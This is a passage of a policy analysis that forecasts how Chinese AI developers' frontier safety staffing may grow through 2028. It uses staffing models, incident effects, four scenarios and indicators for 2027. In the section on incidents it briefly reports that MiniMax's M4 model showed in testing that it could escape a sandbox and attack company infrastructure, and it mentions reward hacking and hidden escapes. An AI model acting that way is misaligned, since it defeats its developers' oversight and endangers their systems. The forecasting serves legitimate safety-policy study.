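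That timing makes diplomacy look more effective than it was. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro four weeks after the summit, and it must have decided what to remove from the training data before the summit. None of the companies is known to have cited the talks, which set no requirements for them. The summit may have made it safer for Chinese companies to discuss loss of control in public, since China's president was doing so, but that would better explain why they publicized safety work than why they spent money on it.

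Foreign pressure doesn't explain the steps much better. The White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned chips. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of stealing the output of American models to train their own, a charge China called "groundless". Removing hacking data addresses neither accusation. A company that wanted to satisfy Washington would have done better to show where its chips and training data came from.

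On the other hand, Chinese companies did more safety work that autumn, while American accusations and chip limits were increasing. If this pressure had made them reject safety as a form of containment, we would expect them to have done less. The accusations could still have held them back somewhat, but not enough to reverse the trend.

McGuire's theory fits the behavior of governments better. After six months of talks, China had accepted no limit on its models, as he predicted. But Trump didn't want limits either, so we can't tell from the outcome whether Beijing would have refused a serious offer. Bessent doubted there would be talks at all if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. But McGuire himself says China had long wanted a dialogue, so its willingness to talk is weak evidence that American pressure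 was working.

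## How much is Chinese frontier safety investment likely to grow?

The number of people working on frontier safety at a leading Chinese developer will probably double or triple over the next two years. This estimate comes from a simple model with assumed inputs, because the few published forecasts give no figures. Much of the growth would come from companies getting bigger, so the share of staff working on safety could rise much less than their number, or even fall.

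### What others have predicted

The newsletter Inferential Gap published the most direct forecast on 26 May 2026. It said "some baseline increase" in frontier safety investment was likely as Chinese models became more capable and incidents more frequent, but not how large or how soon. It also gave reasons to expect slow growth: many of the Chinese researchers its author had met found AI catastrophes far-fetched, or trusted the government to step in if models became dangerous.

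Two of the author's other predictions can already be checked. In May the author expected several Chinese companies to rush to meet the EU's rules before enforcement began in August, but there is little sign that they did. In August, just after Zhipu delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, the author expected rivals with similarly capable models to come under pressure to do the same. By December Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax had all restricted a model or tightened their release rules. The second prediction has been more accurate, although Zhipu's example may not have been the reason for these changes.

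In November CMLKevin and Sun predicted that "near-future warning shots" would gradually make Chinese companies and the state notice the dangers of reward hacking, but they gave no figure either.

One expert's comments suggest slower growth. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American economics think tank, told Thompson (*How China Thinks About AI*, 2026) that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers and think they can "piggyback" on American work on alignment and security. If they are right, they can put off much of their own safety spending.

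There seems to be no published expert survey on how much Chinese safety effort will grow, and forecasting sites mostly cover other topics. Metaculus' *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* (2024) had 37 forecasters, but it was about capability. The closest safety question is Mantic's *Will the US and China Release a Joint Statement*, on whether the two governments' official dialogue will commit to a shared safety benchmark by the end of 2027. The market put the probability at 25%, with very little trading, and a joint benchmark wouldn't necessarily lead anyone to hire more staff.

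Chinese researchers may also be less inclined to make such forecasts. In *Nathan Goes to China*, the host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution describes asking a Chinese professor of AI safety whether colleagues compared their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, and whether they had read the American scenario *AI 2027*. The professor said no to both and called the scenario "too political". A more practical obstacle is that nobody could check the forecasts afterwards, because developers don't publish the size of their safety teams.

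### A company with eight safety researchers

A hypothetical company with 1,000 researchers, eight of them working on frontier safety, would have a safety share of 0.8%. Eight is within the rough estimate of five to ten specialists at each leading developer, but the 1,000 is an assumption.

If a lab with 1,000 researchers grows its research staff by 30% a year, it will have 1,690 researchers after two years. If the share working on safety also doubles from 0.8% to 1.6%, about 27 of them will work on safety. If the share stays at 0.8%, only about 14 will.

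| Yearly growth in research staff | Safety share after two years | All researchers | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 1,000 | 16 |
| 30% | 0.8% | 1,690 | 14 |
| 30% | 1.6% | 1,690 | 27 |
| 74% | 0.8% | 3,028 | 24 |

The last row uses a figure from Caixin Global's *China's AI Hiring Boom Belies a Struggling Job Market* (2026), which reports that Chinese job postings for AI roles rose 74.1% in 2025, after increases of 36.5% in 2024 and 8.5% in 2023. Postings count vacancies across the whole economy, including replacements for people who leave, so the research staff of leading developers probably grew more slowly. Still, a company that did grow this fast would triple its safety team without giving safety a higher priority.

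A constant share might look like a success to some Chinese researchers. Since 2024 Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, has promoted a "45-degree line", the idea that safety should rise in step with capability. Zhou was talking about model performance, not budgets. But a company that applied the idea to staffing, by expanding safety and capability work at the same rate, would end up with 14 safety researchers instead of 27. The Cognitive Revolution reports that Chinese models are visibly below the line, so catching up would probably take a rising share.

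If total staff grew 30% a year, the safety team would shrink only if its share of staff fell by more than two-fifths, to below 0.47%. That could happen if a company moved its safety staff to other work before a big launch.

Safety spending could grow much faster than the number of safety staff if Zhipu keeps its promise to spend about 10 billion yuan (roughly $1.5 billion) on interpretability research. Inferential Gap reports that co-founder Tang Jie made this promise in a letter to employees on 11 July 2026.

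There are reasons to discount the promise. Zhipu was selling about $4 billion of new shares around that time, and it needed the letter to persuade investors that long-term research should come before revenue. Zhipu also signed the Seoul safety commitments in 2024, but an independent tracker found no evidence that it had carried out any of their five main parts by the February 2025 deadline. The forecast below therefore counts people and excludes the 10 billion yuan.

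### Adding incidents

Incidents can be added to the model by assuming that each one raises the safety share by *b* percentage points, and that the effect then fades with a half-life of one year. If *b* is 1, the addition is a full point at first, half a point after a year and a quarter of a point after two. Over its whole life, one incident adds as much as 1.44 points lasting a year (1 divided by the natural logarithm of 2). If incidents happen every *T* years, the long-run average is:

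average addition to the safety share = *b* × 1.44 / *T*

The table applies this to the company with 1,690 researchers and a basic safety share of 0.8%.

| Assumption | Average addition | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|
| An incident every two years, *b* = 1 | 0.72 points | 26 |
| An incident every six months, *b* = 1 | 2.9 points | 62 |
| Every six months, but *b* falls to 0.25 as people get used to them | 0.72 points | 26 |
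| Every six months, *b* = 1, but only one in four becomes known | 0.72 points | 26 |
| Every six months, *b* = 0.1 | 0.29 points | 18 |

The average takes time to build up, so with an incident every six months, the addition would average only about 1.6 points over the first two years.

People could also get used to incidents gradually. If an incident occurred every six months and each had 80% of the effect of the one before, the addition would peak at about 1.7 points after 18 months, then fall to 0.7 points by the end of the fifth year. More frequent incidents would therefore produce a burst of safety work followed by a decline, unless they also became more serious.

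Suppressing reports has the same effect on the average as making incidents rarer. A company that hides an escape may still respond to it, but its rivals and the regulator can't. People also hear of fewer incidents and get used to them more slowly, so a hidden incident that comes out later may cause a bigger reaction, as the tainted milk did.

Nobody has measured *b*, but 1 is probably too high for an ordinary incident, because it would mean that a company with 1,000 researchers moved or hired ten people after each incident. Even if ByteDance's ten vacancies were such a response, they came from only one developer. If one of nine equally large developers reacted that strongly and the others did nothing, the average *b* would be 0.11, and an incident every six months would add about 0.3 points.

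MiniMax is a clearer case of a developer reacting to its own model. Ma reported in December that MiniMax strengthened its internal defences after its M4 model showed, in testing and training, that it could escape a sandbox and attack the company's own infrastructure. This shows that *b* can be above zero at a Chinese company, but not by how much, because MiniMax gave no figures for staff or cost. Hardening servers is also partly ordinary security work.

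The one-year half-life is another assumption, and doubling it would double every addition in the table. A new department may outlast the news that prompted it, since managers rarely dismiss a team just because the coverage has stopped, but an inspection campaign may fade within months.

Readers who change these numbers could count the same growth twice. Stronger models cause more incidents, so if the safety share doubles over two years, some of that increase may already be a response to incidents.

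### Four scenarios

Each scenario starts with the same company at the end of 2026 and runs for two years. The ranges come from the assumptions explained below the table.

| Scenario | Trigger | Safety share at the end of 2028 | Safety researchers (8 now) | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | Models improve, with no severe accident or new law | 1.0–1.6% | 17–27 | Leading developers' safety teams are no larger at the end of 2027 |
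| Serious domestic incident | A Chinese model causes visible harm in China | 1.3–2.3% | 21–39 | Six months later, officials have punished people and restricted releases, but developers have hired nobody for safety |
| Binding law | Regulators or the legislature make tests for severe risks compulsory | 1.3–2.8% | 22–47 | Companies comply with paperwork and the same staff |
| Intensified racing | Developers think that a few months' lead will decide who wins | 0.4–0.7% | 9–16 | The safety share rises while releases speed up |

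**Steady growth** assumes that research staff grow 30% a year and that the safety share rises to between 1.25 and 2 times its present level. Developers' own release rules should produce some of that rise as their models approach the best closed ones. ByteDance's recruitment also suggests growth, because its Seed unit said in the advertisement, reported by AsiaOne, that safety would help determine whether models can be deployed at scale. That gives Seed a commercial reason to keep the team. But state advisers who rank loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, and labs that hope to borrow American methods, would keep growth towards the lower end.

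**A serious domestic incident** adds one percentage point to steady growth when it happens, and the effect then fades. By the end of 2028, 0.25 points would remain if the incident came at the start of the period, and about 0.7 points if it came six months before the end. A disaster with many deaths could have a much larger effect.

China's 2025 national emergency plan already puts AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*. The plan should make the first response faster, but the response might not include much research. The podcast's host found Chinese officials and researchers confident that they could remove a dangerous open model from domestic platforms. If removal seemed to work, officials might feel less need to pay for safer models, although copies would still be available abroad. That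 would match the government's response to earlier accidents, which was mostly to restrict activities and punish people.

**A binding law** adds five to 20 specialists to the steady-growth figures. As assumed earlier, a narrow agent standard adds five and a broad duty to manage extreme risks adds 20. Regulators could impose binding rules without the AI law still under study, by adding compulsory tests to the registration system. Chinese officials have slowed the AI industry to regulate it before. According to The Cognitive Revolution, they held up the launch of Chinese chatbots for about six months in 2023 while they wrote standards.

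A rule might have more effect than further voluntary pledges. The host suspects that Chinese companies and officials both see setting standards as the government's job, so a company that published its own might seem to be overstepping. DeepSeek's December policy is a counterexample, but many companies may still be waiting for instructions.

Compulsory tests would cost a lot compared with present safety spending but little compared with the developers' budgets. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a large American company might spend $25 million to match the work of two nonprofit testers, METR and Apollo Research. That is about a thousandth of the estimated cost of training OpenAI's GPT-6. If each of China's nine leading developers spent that much every year, the total would be $225 million, roughly three to six times the estimate for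 the country's present effort. DeepSeek's $25 million would be about 0.6% of the $4 billion a year assumed earlier.

**Intensified racing** assumes research staff grow 50% a year, to 2,250, while the safety share falls. The company still ends up with more safety researchers than it has now. Chorzempa says some Chinese labs already talk on earnings calls about trying to "unleash" recursive self-improvement. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma between the two countries is real, though he doubts superintelligence would give either a decisive advantage. Racing could also lead American labs to stop publishing their methods to protect their lead, which would weaken the case for borrowing them.

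Steady growth is the most likely of the four scenarios because it needs nothing unusual to happen. As a rough judgment, its probability is 55%, with 20% for binding rules, 15% for intensified racing and 10% for a serious domestic incident. Weighting the midpoint of each scenario's range by these probabilities gives about 24 safety researchers, three times the present number. The scenarios can overlap, since an incident could lead regulators to impose binding rules.

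### What to watch in 2027

Several recurring publications should make it possible to test the forecast during 2027. The dates below assume that each organisation keeps to its 2026 timetable.

| Date in 2027 | Indicator | Level in 2026 | Sign of real growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early April | TC260's priorities for new standards | Agent safety and guardrails, but not biological misuse | Tests for severe misuse or loss of control |
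| Late May | Concordia AI's first-quarter risk report | Misuse safeguards improving, loss-of-control safety stagnating | Loss-of-control safety improves too |
| June and July | Safety evaluations by the state think tank CAICT | A frontier category, with few published results | Results for named models on deception and misuse |
| Mid-July | Concordia AI's annual survey | 57 papers in April | At least 85 papers in April, counted by the same rules |
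| October | ByteDance Seed's safety team, a year after it advertised | Ten vacancies | All ten filled, and more advertised |
| December | A year of DeepSeek's risk policy | No major test yet | DeepSeek holds back a model it could have released |
| All year | Independent tests in system cards | Tencent's Hy4 | At least four of the nine leading developers |

The threshold of 85 papers corresponds to growth of about 50% in a year. It is the weakest test in the table because the count is noisy and most of the papers come from universities.

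Safety headcounts would be the best measure of investment, but someone would have to collect them. CMLKevin and Sun have contacts inside the labs and could ask each lab how many people spend at least half their time on severe misuse or loss-of-control risks, then ask again a year later.

Job advertisements are easier to count from outside. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Ho, 2026) used them to infer Chinese labs' strategies. If 0.8% of a sample that size were for frontier safety, there would be about 13 such postings. Chance alone would seldom double that to 26, but a smaller change would be hard to distinguish from chance. For ByteDance, the count should also record each job's location. AsiaOne reported that Seed was recruiting in San Jose, California, as well as in Beijing and Shanghai, and a hire in San Jose would add to the company's investment without adding a safety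 researcher in China.

Tracking published safety tests also requires a consistent definition. In May 2026, Inferential Gap found no safety evaluation results in the latest technical documents from eight leading Chinese developers. In August, The Cognitive Revolution reported that five of ten companies published safety evaluations. The first check covered only each developer's newest model, which may explain most of the difference. That check is also more useful to repeat, because an old report about an old model is weak evidence of current effort.

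CAICT's benchmark includes tests for power-seeking, but its update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only hallucination results, according to ChinAI. ChinAI also reported that CAICT promised to publish the results of its 2026 round. If the 2027 results again cover mostly everyday problems such as hallucination, a rising number of CAICT certificates won't be good evidence of frontier safety investment.

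Delayed releases also need careful interpretation. Inferential Gap argued that Zhipu should not have set a date for releasing GLM-5.3's weights, so that testing could take as long as needed. If a company was about to lose its lead but still extended a delay because of a problem it had found, that would be stronger evidence against the racing scenario than several more published policies.

In October 2025, AI Frontiers found that the China AI Safety and Development Association had no dedicated staff or budget of its own, and suggested that a larger domestic role for it would show that China's leaders were taking frontier risks more seriously. If the association hired 20 testers in 2027 and gained the right to examine models before release, the binding-law scenario would become much more likely. If it still has no dedicated staff at the end of 2027, most of the growth will have to come from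 companies and universities.
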